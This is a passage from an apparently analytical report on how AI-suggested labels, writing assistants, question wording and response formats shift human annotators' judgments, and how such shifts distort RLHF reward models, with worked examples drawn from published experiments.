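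Companies could use their existing records to compare how experienced annotators and newcomers label the same prompts in the same week, so that changes in the news or the model could not explain any difference. The experienced group would include only people who had stayed, so a fair comparison would include only newcomers who go on to stay as long. Survey researchers use similar comparisons to separate panel conditioning from the effect of people dropping out. The comparison would show whether labels had changed, and asking both groups a few questions unrelated to the work would begin to show whether anything else had.

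If annotation changed people's values by d = 0.24, the average effect of asking about intentions, a randomised study would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. With a workforce the size of OpenAI's 40 contractors, split into two groups of 20, the study would have the same chance only if the effect were about 0.9, larger than any effect in the bargaining experiments.

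## How labels suggested by an AI move annotators

To save time, a company can have a language model label each item first and ask people to review its labels. Annotators can reject any suggestion, but in experiments the suggestions changed people's labels a great deal, and some of the influence continued after the suggestions stopped.

### Reviewing an AI's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccine decisions. Community workers had listed 20 themes, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family, and the crowdworkers ticked every theme a speaker mentioned. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme normally counted if at least three of them ticked it.

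The control group worked unaided. Other annotators saw the themes that GPT-4 picked for the same excerpt, in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or coloured highlights on the suggested answers. The table shows the share of GPT-4's themes that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With suggestions |
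|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference, since the majority chose more than 80 percent of the suggested themes in all three versions. Unanimous agreement was most common with highlighting. When Schroeder and colleagues used suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model made by Meta, the majority chose 65 percent of them.

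Developers often use human labels to grade a model, and a common grade is the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that the humans also gave, with recall, the share of the humans' labels that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose GPT-4 labels 20 excerpts as containing a theme and unaided annotators label 15, with 8 excerpts in common. GPT-4's precision is 8/20, its recall is 8/15, and its F1 is 0.46. Now suppose the annotators see GPT-4's labels and accept 8 of the 12 they would have left out. They then label 23 excerpts, 16 of them shared with GPT-4, and F1 rises to 0.74 even though GPT-4's labels haven't changed.

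GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Each model appeared better because its suggestions had influenced the labels it was graded against. Having five annotators vote doesn't solve this, because all five saw the same suggestions.

The unaided score of 0.47 isn't necessarily the true one either. Crowdworkers agreed with one another only weakly or moderately on these themes, so some of their disagreements with GPT-4 may have been their own mistakes. The community workers who wrote the list had also labelled excerpts, and their labels would be a more independent standard. A second AI would be a poor standard, because GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other (F1 of 0.62) more closely than either model's matched the unaided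 crowd's. This suggests that the two models apply some themes similarly to each other but differently from the crowd.

The suggestions could also have changed what a researcher concluded about the speakers. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, making data the least common of three personal motives. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which put data in a tie for second.

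### Why people take suggestions

If a note beside the two responses about the colleague reads "AI choice: B" and the annotator clicks B, she may have anchored on the suggestion, starting from B and adjusting too little. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that even a number from a wheel of fortune can anchor people's estimates. People who saw the wheel stop at 65 gave higher estimates of the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries than people who saw it stop at 10.

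She may instead have learned from the suggestion, taking it as evidence of what the guidelines mean by a good answer. She may have deferred to it to save the effort of reading both responses. Or it may have persuaded her by leading her to a reason for B. All of these produce the same click but predict different results in other conditions.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
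| Anchoring | People move towards suggestions they know to be random, and stop when the suggestions stop |
| Learning | Their later, unaided labels follow the AI's pattern, especially if they think it reliable |
| Saving effort | They spend less time reading, miss planted errors, and follow the AI less when accuracy pays more |
| Persuasion | A good reason moves them more than a bare label, and they apply it to related questions |

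Schroeder and colleagues' results are only limited evidence of how GPT-4's suggestions moved annotators. Annotators who saw suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, so they don't seem to have clicked through without reading. But they also had to rate the suggestions, which accounts for some of the extra time. They failed easy check questions about as often as the control group, which rules out general carelessness, though someone could pass the easy questions and still defer on the hard excerpts. Annotators with suggestions generally felt that they understood the task better, which could reflect learning or just the comfort of being given an answer.

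### After the suggestions stop

Removing the suggestions helps separate these explanations. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. For some participants, more dark cells than light meant that the patient was ill. A randomly chosen group also saw a recommendation from a supposed AI above each image. In the first two experiments, the recommendation was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the ten that had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light.

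In a first experiment with 169 students, those with the AI got about a fifth of these ten images wrong, compared with under a tenth for those without it. Two further experiments added a second phase to see what people did when the AI was introduced or removed. The table shows how often they got the 40/60 images wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (199 people) | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
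| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third (197 people) | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People seem to have learned the AI's rule. Anchoring and saving effort can't easily explain their errors on images that came with no suggestion. Vicente and Matute consider the possibility that people had stopped looking closely and needed time to recover. But careless looking should have caused just as many errors on the mirror-image samples, with 60 percent dark cells and 40 percent light, and people who no longer had the AI's suggestions got only 1 or 2 percent of those wrong.

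People also applied the AI's rule to new cases. In the third experiment, some images had evenly split cells, so the instructions didn't determine an answer. People who had already used the AI chose the side it favoured on an average of 3.7 of 5 such images, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't used it yet. Four in five participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, and many followed it anyway. Practising alone first didn't protect people from the AI's influence either. People varied widely, and some probably adopted the AI's rule almost completely while others ignored it.

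In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In the first experiment, 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy on average. They answered "sad" 53 percent of the time, when the right figure was 50 percent. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

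The classifier exaggerated the lean because the labels were noisy. If people answer at random but say "sad" 53 percent of the time, the best guess for every set is "sad", and a classifier trained on labels like that gave the same answer every time. When the researchers used accurate labels with the same lean, the classifier's lean stayed at 3 percentage points.

Fifty new people then judged 300 sets. After each judgment, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers went from 51 percent "sad" in the first 50 sets to 61 percent in the last 50. People who saw another person's answers instead showed no such drift. People's beliefs about the source also mattered. When the researchers passed the classifier off as a person, or passed people's answers off as an AI's, the share of "sad" answers reached only about 55 percent.

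People answered before seeing the AI's verdict, so they couldn't have copied it or anchored on it. They had learned to expect sadness, which is reasonable when someone believes the system is better at the task.

In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, a hundred people repeatedly chose which of six photographed people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed White men. The share of choices that went to a White man rose from 32 to 38 percent, while in a group that looked at abstract patterns it went from 28 to 27 percent. The researchers replicated the effect in a follow-up but didn't test how long it lasted. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias and predictive text, notes that earlier experiments had briefly shifted people's implicit biases, but that these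 biases are hard to change meaningfully.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Writing about public issues can involve people's convictions, unlike judging cells and faces. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A randomly chosen third wrote without suggestions. The others saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue for one side.

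In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions about as far the other way (d = 0.19). People wrote what they did partly to save effort, because the quickest writers followed the assistant most. But people who took four to six minutes also followed it, and participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

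Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the task, because they worried that people would then stick to what they had said. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand. Even these recollections leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) replicated and extended the result with 2,582 people. Four of the six researchers had worked on the first study, so this isn't an independent replication. Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's view, on a five-point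 scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so the arguments can explain only part of the effect.

About 30 percent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. Comparing them with the whole control group isn't a clean test, because they selected themselves by refusing the suggestions. But in the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused started further from the assistant's view than the control group did, and the comparison probably understates how far they moved.

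Unlike the earlier study, the second experiment asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, but the control group didn't. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, didn't reduce the shift.

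A warning might weaken ordinary persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. The topics and the warnings differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Autocomplete may influence writers partly by changing which ideas come to mind. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished thinking of their own points, and then built on it. They felt in control because they could edit anything. If a suggestion raised a topic, that topic was more likely to appear in the essay, even when accepted text was excluded. Some of that link would exist anyway, because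 an assistant that continues a writer's text tends to suggest points the writer was already likely to make. Even so, a change in which ideas come to mind could explain how suggestions shift the opinions of people who accept none of the text. This fits Zaller and Feldman's view that a person's answer depends on the considerations they have in mind.

Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on two other possible explanations, cognitive dissonance and self-perception. The large essay replication by Vaidis and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the dissonance explanation. An annotator who writes justifications with autocomplete would be in a similar position to these writers. One who only sees a suggested label writes nothing, so she may be less affected.

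### Whether the changes reach people's values

To count as a shift in values, a change in annotators' judgments has to outlast the session, be caused by the suggestions themselves, and extend to judgments the task didn't cover.

| Study | What people judged | When measured | Comparison | Beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Themes in a conversation | While suggestions were visible | Separate unaided group | Not tested |
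| Vicente and Matute | Proportions of coloured cells | Later in the session | Random assignment | New images, same question |
| Glickman and Sharot | Faces, moving dots, likely managers | During the session | Earlier answers or other groups | New items, same questions |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Whether social media is good | After writing | Random assignment | Survey on the same topic |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Policy issues | After writing | Control group | Survey on the same topic |

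None of the studies shows an effect that lasts for days. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but their participants began the unaided phase right after the assisted one. The participants applied the AI's rule to new images, but a rule for sorting cells isn't something a person cares about.

The policy experiments come closest to measuring values. But someone who turns against the death penalty after writing that it doesn't deter crime may have changed only a belief about its effects, and still care about the same things as before. Asking participants weeks later about a punishment question that doesn't involve deterrence would be a better test.

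### When agreeing with the AI is an improvement

Suggestions can make annotators more accurate. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their own first estimates were off by 13.5 points on average, down from 15.0. When 50 other people worked only with that algorithm, their error fell by 3.6 points. An algorithm whose estimates were 25 points too high raised people's estimates by about 2 points in the main experiment. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers found that both had influenced them equally. Annotators therefore can't be relied on to tell whether suggestions are improving their judgments or biasing them.

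An AI can be right most of the time and still make annotators less accurate. Vicente and Matute's AI was right on five images out of six, but in their second experiment, people who used it got about 3.5 of the 60 images wrong, compared with fewer than one for people working alone. Suggestions help when the AI is right about items the annotator would have got wrong. For example, if the AI flags a court case in a chatbot's answer as nonexistent, the annotator can look it up and improve her label for a reason that anyone can check.

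Suggestions can also help annotators correct slips. An annotator who clicked A when she meant B would probably welcome a message showing that the AI had chosen B. But if the message appears only when she disagrees with the AI, the labels can lean towards the AI's choices even if every correction is right. Suppose she makes 100 slips, half of them towards the AI's choice. She can correct the 50 that disagree with the AI, but the 50 that match it stay in the data. Asking her to confirm a random sample of her labels would avoid this bias.

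Suggestions are hardest to justify when the company wants to learn what annotators value. If it wants to know how people weigh directness against caution, a label that follows the AI reflects the AI's weighting, even if that weighting is sensible. Showing the annotator a consideration on each side, such as the risk of a false accusation and the harm of staying silent, would inform her without telling her which response to choose. There would be more reason to consider her new label an improvement if she still stood by it a week later, with no suggestion on the screen and after hearing the best case for the other response.

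A company can also have annotators answer before they see the suggestion, and store both answers. The writing experiment in *Borrowed or kept?* enforced this order in one group by hiding the AI panel until people had written down their own position and an outline. This protects the answer to the current item but not later answers. People in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment always answered first, yet within 300 judgments their first answers had moved towards the AI's.

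## How wording and response format move annotators

Even without an AI suggestion, the company chooses the question an annotator sees and the format for answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes designing these interfaces as more of an art than a science, because researchers have done little work on how small changes to them affect people. Existing studies show that people often judge the same outputs differently when the format changes, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from the format rather than ordinary inconsistency.

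### Two ways to judge a drive

"Which do you prefer?" can have two sensible readings. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a simple driving game. Participants compared pairs of short clips and said which path they preferred. In one example, the vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the drive.

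Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, and each clip shows three moves. In the coin clip, it drives directly away from the goal and picks up a coin on the third move. In the goal clip, it drives straight towards the goal, but the clip ends before it arrives.

Partial return is the number of points the vehicle earns within the clip. The coin clip earns −3 + 1 = −2 and the goal clip earns −3, so partial return favours the coin clip. Regret measures how far the driving falls short of the best possible play. When every move has a certain result:

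$$\text{regret} = \text{best score from the start} - (\text{points in the clip} + \text{best score from where it ends})$$

The best score from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. The goal clip ends two moves from the goal, so the vehicle can still finish with −3 + 48 = 45, and the clip's regret is 0. The coin clip ends eight moves away, so the vehicle can finish with at most −2 + 42 = 40. The coin clip's regret is therefore 5, which makes the goal clip better by this measure.

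Either quantity can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. The predicted chance that someone prefers the coin clip is 73 percent with partial return and under 1 percent with regret. If annotators judge the driver's decisions while the engineers assume the annotators are adding up points, the reward model will be based on a misreading of their clicks.

Most work on learning from clips, including that of Christiano and colleagues, assumes that annotators judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. The distinction between reward within the clip and reward after it mostly disappears when an annotator judges a single chatbot response. It could matter more for long conversations and multi-step tasks, where the benefit of a good step may come only after the part that the annotator sees.

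### Changing the display, the training or the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the scoring rules, then tested three ways of making people's answers fit one of the two standards, comparing each with a control group. The table shows how often people picked the clip that ranked higher under the target standard, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

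| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity beside each clip | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to use it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

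In the first experiment, every group answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" The researchers didn't tell people to use the numbers on the screen, but many evidently did. A company couldn't copy this method, because it would already need to know the reward function it was trying to learn.

Training is more practical. People learned to calculate one of the quantities, worked through an example and practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12. They then compared 50 new pairs.

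To see whether the training carried over, the researchers moved other groups from the delivery game to a spaceship game with different scoring. Training in partial return still worked, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to focus and felt less able to do the calculation. The control group also favoured the lower-regret clip 73 percent of the time without training, which left less room for improvement.

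The last intervention changed only the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers towards partial return by about 10 points, but asking about decision-making made no clear difference.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the group's answers moved significantly towards regret, which measures how good the decision was.

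The groups in all but the first experiment were small, and the statistical tests treated each comparison as independent even though each person made about 50. The researchers also replaced people who misunderstood the game or failed an attention check. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups were alike. The first experiment provides the strongest evidence of an effect because it had more people and found shifts of 20 to 27 points, although the researchers lost their records of whom they had excluded from it.

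Making answers fit the assumed standard didn't always produce a better reward model. Training people to judge clips by partial return made the results worse, probably because most of the clips were the same length. If the learned reward were one point too high for every move, two three-move clips would each gain three points, so comparing them couldn't reveal the error. But the extra point could make the vehicle keep driving when it should finish. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one drive ended early.

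### Whether the underlying preference stayed the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they influence how people express preferences without seeking to alter the reward function behind them. This is plausible, but their experiments can't establish it. The reward function was a set of points the researchers taught participants, so it reveals little about what participants cared about outside the game. They also did not measure participants' own values before or after the experiments.

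The researchers considered whether the interventions had taught people the scoring rules better. They argue that one group's answers would then have fitted both standards best, which didn't happen. This is a reasonable argument against the interventions having changed what people knew, but it doesn't address whether they changed what people value.

The training experiment has a further problem, because the researchers changed the question as well as the training. They asked people trained in partial return "which path has the highest score so far?", an arithmetic question that someone could answer correctly while preferring the other path. The spaceship experiment followed the same procedure, so its positive result may show only that people could do the same arithmetic in a new game.

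A survey after the training experiment gives some support to the researchers' claim. People rated from 1 to 7 how often they agreed that the better path was always the one their training favoured. The average was 6.3 for people trained in regret, but only 4.2 for those trained in partial return. Many in the second group seem to have applied a rule they didn't fully accept, as one would expect if training had changed their answers and not their preferences. But the researchers didn't survey people before the training, so the training could also have changed how much they agreed.

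A direct test would be to ask the trained groups "Which path do you prefer?" at the end. If their answers matched the control group's, the training would have changed only how they answered the earlier question. If their answers still differed, their preferences about driving might have changed, or they might have assumed the researchers still wanted them to use the rule.

A change of wording can also make a question clearer without steering anyone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing one, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. A person can hold both views, and her answer depends on which one the question is about. The risk is that a company will choose the question that suits its software and treat the answer as her overall view. In experiments comparing partial return with regret, the control group's answers always fitted regret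 better. Training people to judge by partial return would therefore give the company tidier data about a standard they were less inclined to use.

### Rating one response or choosing between two

A company can ask annotators to score each response separately or to choose between two. Annotators can rank the same responses differently under the two methods, just as the gamblers in Las Vegas ranked bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. Ghafouri and colleagues note that such preference reversals also occur between choices and numerical ratings.

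Slovic's explanation is that each question draws attention to different features. Another is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one in good condition, but people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. A torn cover is easy to notice without a comparison, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. An annotator reading a single response may miss an omission that would be obvious beside a fuller answer.

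*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that annotators tended to give higher ratings to AI responses that packed in more information, but to favour accuracy when they compared two responses. The order implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice in 58 percent of 500 pairs.

That figure overstates the conflict. It counts a pair as inconsistent even if an annotator gave both responses a 6 and someone then preferred one of them, which is a milder disagreement than preferring the lower-rated response. Annotators also often disagreed within a single format. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 63 percent of the time, even with half credit when just one side called the pair equal.

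Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 computer science students to judge responses from an Anthropic dataset in two formats. Each student rated 80 responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses presented in 40 pairs.

| Answers compared | Same verdict | Same verdict, or at least one "no preference" |
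|---|---|---|
| One person's ratings and choices | 60% | 88% |
| Two people's choices | 59% | 81% |
| Two people's ratings | 54% | 86% |

A student's answers in the two formats favoured opposite responses only 12 percent of the time. Still, a student's verdicts matched across the formats about as often as two students' verdicts matched when both made choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure related but different things.

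Their study can't show how much of the mismatch comes from the format, because nobody repeated the task in the same format. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people did repeat a task this way, comparing the same pairs of responses again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6 percent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The people and tasks were different, so these figures aren't an exact baseline for the students, but they suggest that a good deal of the students' 40 percent mismatch would have occurred without any change of format.

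The format also affected which pairs of responses looked controversial. Dsouza and Kovatchev found little overlap between the pairs people disagreed on most when rating responses and those they disagreed on most when choosing between them. A company that discards controversial pairs would therefore discard different ones depending on which format it used.

Response format can even affect which AI model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of several responses. When people judged the selected responses by making choices, the system trained on choices had an advantage of 11.2 percentage points over the original model, compared with 5.3 for the system trained on ratings. When people gave ratings instead, the advantage was 4 points for the system trained on choices and 5 for the one trained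 on ratings.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of unstable preferences in two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PRISM, about 1,500 people talked with AI models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. For *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts and had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

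Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 percent) in PluriHarms.

Many of these differences could be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses, so in the other 71 pairs, people may have given different scores because one response was better. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs deserved different ratings. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, people rated the prompt that the researchers considered worse more than 15 points higher for harm.

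The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test of wording. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. On average, people rated the first version of that request about 15 points higher. For the other two pairs, the averages differed by about a point or less, so individual differences in both directions mostly cancelled out. Only the reactor pair suggests that wording shifted ratings in one direction overall, and some people may have thought that its two requests really did differ.

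In one PRISM example, a person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these ratings as a non-attitude because they see no plausible preference that could explain them. But PRISM shows people several replies to an opening message at once, so the person could have rated the same greeting higher when the other replies were worse. That would be a comparison effect, like the one with the dictionaries.

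To find out what caused such changes, the researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical prompt and reply from the same model.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
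| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that just repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

A measurement artefact is an answer that reflects a problem with the task, such as confusion or careless reading. A preference about the neutral answer on Kanye West counts as constructed because the same person could see that answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

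The sample is small, and it includes only people whose scores changed, so it can't show how common each type is among annotators. The researchers also based their classifications partly on whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, which reflects how they applied their categories more than what the annotators were thinking. They partly acknowledge this by calling the classifications interpretations.

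### What the 18.6 percent means

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency by how much each person's ratings varied across prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than by repeated ratings. They divided this variation by the variation expected in random groupings of that person's ratings, so that people who used more of the scale wouldn't automatically look inconsistent.

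Annotators can still score worse on this measure because they judge carefully. Someone who gives a low harm rating to a question about preventing self-harm and a high one to a request for dangerous instructions will have varied ratings within that theme, while someone who reacts only to the topic will look more consistent. The researchers found that the more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, but this doesn't show that their ratings were more accurate.

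The 18.6 percent may also overstate the effect of filtering. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and took the majority verdict. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure appears to combine the two, since 28 is almost 19 percent of the 150 prompts. Removing the less consistent half alone would then change about 11 percent. Removing half the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, especially with so many borderline prompts, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

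Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether inattention could explain their findings, but note that the inconsistencies also appeared among people who passed attention checks. More detailed statistical models might account for the errors, or the errors might cancel out in large datasets. The researchers doubt that either is a complete answer, because some of the differences consistently leaned one way. They accept that nobody yet knows how common the problem is or whether filtering would improve a reward model.

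The taxonomy is useful even if the rates are uncertain, because it separates people who have no view from people who understand the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can answer consistently and still disagree with the other. A consistency check would not detect the two interpretations, and the company would need to clarify the question before treating the disagreement as a difference in values.

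### Answer shifts, not value shifts

None of these studies meets all three tests for a value shift. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of cause because they assigned people to groups at random, but they measured the effects in the same session. In their spaceship game, they tested whether a rule carried over to new clips, and only the partial return rule did. They didn't test whether people judged anything differently outside a scoring game. The studies of ratings and choices compare formats without checking whether using one changes people later. The ten people who returned after three days had received no intervention, so their changed answers show instability, not an effect of the interface.

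The evidence therefore indicates that annotators' answers shift, most clearly when researchers put a score beside each clip. A lasting change in values remains possible, particularly if a company trains people for weeks to judge by a single standard. To test for this, the company could randomly assign annotators to judge either immediate outcomes or the quality of decisions. A month after the work ended, both groups could assess a doctor whose patient had died after a sensible treatment. If the group that judged outcomes blamed the doctor more, the training would have affected how they judge people as well as how they label clips.

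## How shifted answers enter a reward model, and which checks reveal them

AI suggestions, question wording and repetition can all shift an annotator's answers. The effect on the trained model depends less on the size of the shifts than on whether they go in the same direction across annotators.

### A score that depends on the annotator's state

In the usual Bradley-Terry formula, a response has one score, whoever reads it and whenever they do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who proposed that stress might change annotators' labels, let the score also depend on the annotator's state $s$. The same formula works for other influences, such as a suggestion on the screen or a choice she made an hour ago:

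$$P_s(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A \mid s) - r(x,B \mid s)\big)$$

The dataset doesn't record the state, so engineers fit the reward model to the average over all the states in which people worked:

$$\bar{P}(A \succ B \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[P_s(A \succ B \mid x)\big] \qquad \text{fitted gap} = \log \frac{\bar{P}}{1 - \bar{P}}$$

Suppose annotators score response A 0.2 above response B, so A gets 55 percent of choices. If half of them move 0.4 towards A and half move 0.4 towards B, A still gets 55 percent, because the shifts almost cancel. Larger shifts cancel less. With shifts of 2 in each direction, one half chooses A 90 percent of the time and the other half 14 percent. The average is 52 percent, so the fitted gap is 0.08 instead of 0.2. The reward model still ranks A first, but it understates the preference, and more labels won't correct this.

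In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that the fitted ranking matches the average preference if the shifts for different responses are independent, average to zero and follow the same fairly ordinary distribution, such as a bell curve.

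The ranking can go wrong when shifts are lopsided. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want to hear about a grant for low-income students. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer other content, while a minority would benefit greatly. The average benefit favours mentioning the grant, but most clicks go against it. Temporary states can have the same effect. If four fifths of labels move 1 unit towards B and one fifth move 4 units towards A, the average shift is zero, yet A's share falls from 55 to about 45 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average preference from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

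A shift that most people share is simpler and does more damage. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, stress makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of response in a fifth of the labels. That response's overall share rises by 3 points, and collecting a million labels instead of a thousand doesn't reduce the shift. If the share was 50 percent before, the fitted reward gap between the two kinds of response rises from 0 to 0.12.

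Such a shift is also hard to notice when annotators work under similar conditions. If 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200, and answers within a team have a correlation of 0.1, their answers are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. The margin of error on A's share then grows from about 3 points to about 14, which would hide a 3-point shift.

### One pair of responses, two kinds of shift

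Now suppose every annotator starts with the same gap of 0.2 and judges the pair twice. The table compares two possible influences of equal size.

| What changes | A's share in the second round | Annotators who choose the same response twice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 50.5% |
| Each annotator moves 0.4 towards the response she chose first | 56% | 60% |
| A suggestion in both rounds moves everyone 0.4 towards B | 45% | 50.5% |

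In the second row, an annotator who first chose A now has a gap of 0.6 and chooses A again 65 percent of the time. An annotator who first chose B has a gap of −0.2 and chooses B again 55 percent of the time. Since 55 percent chose A first, the share who repeat their choice is 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 60 percent.

A consistency check would therefore be misleading about which of these two cases changed the labels more. Choosing barely changed the label totals but made annotators look more reliable, while the suggestion reversed the majority without changing consistency. Even if the suggestion appeared only in the second round, agreement between the rounds would fall by just one percentage point, to 49.5 percent.

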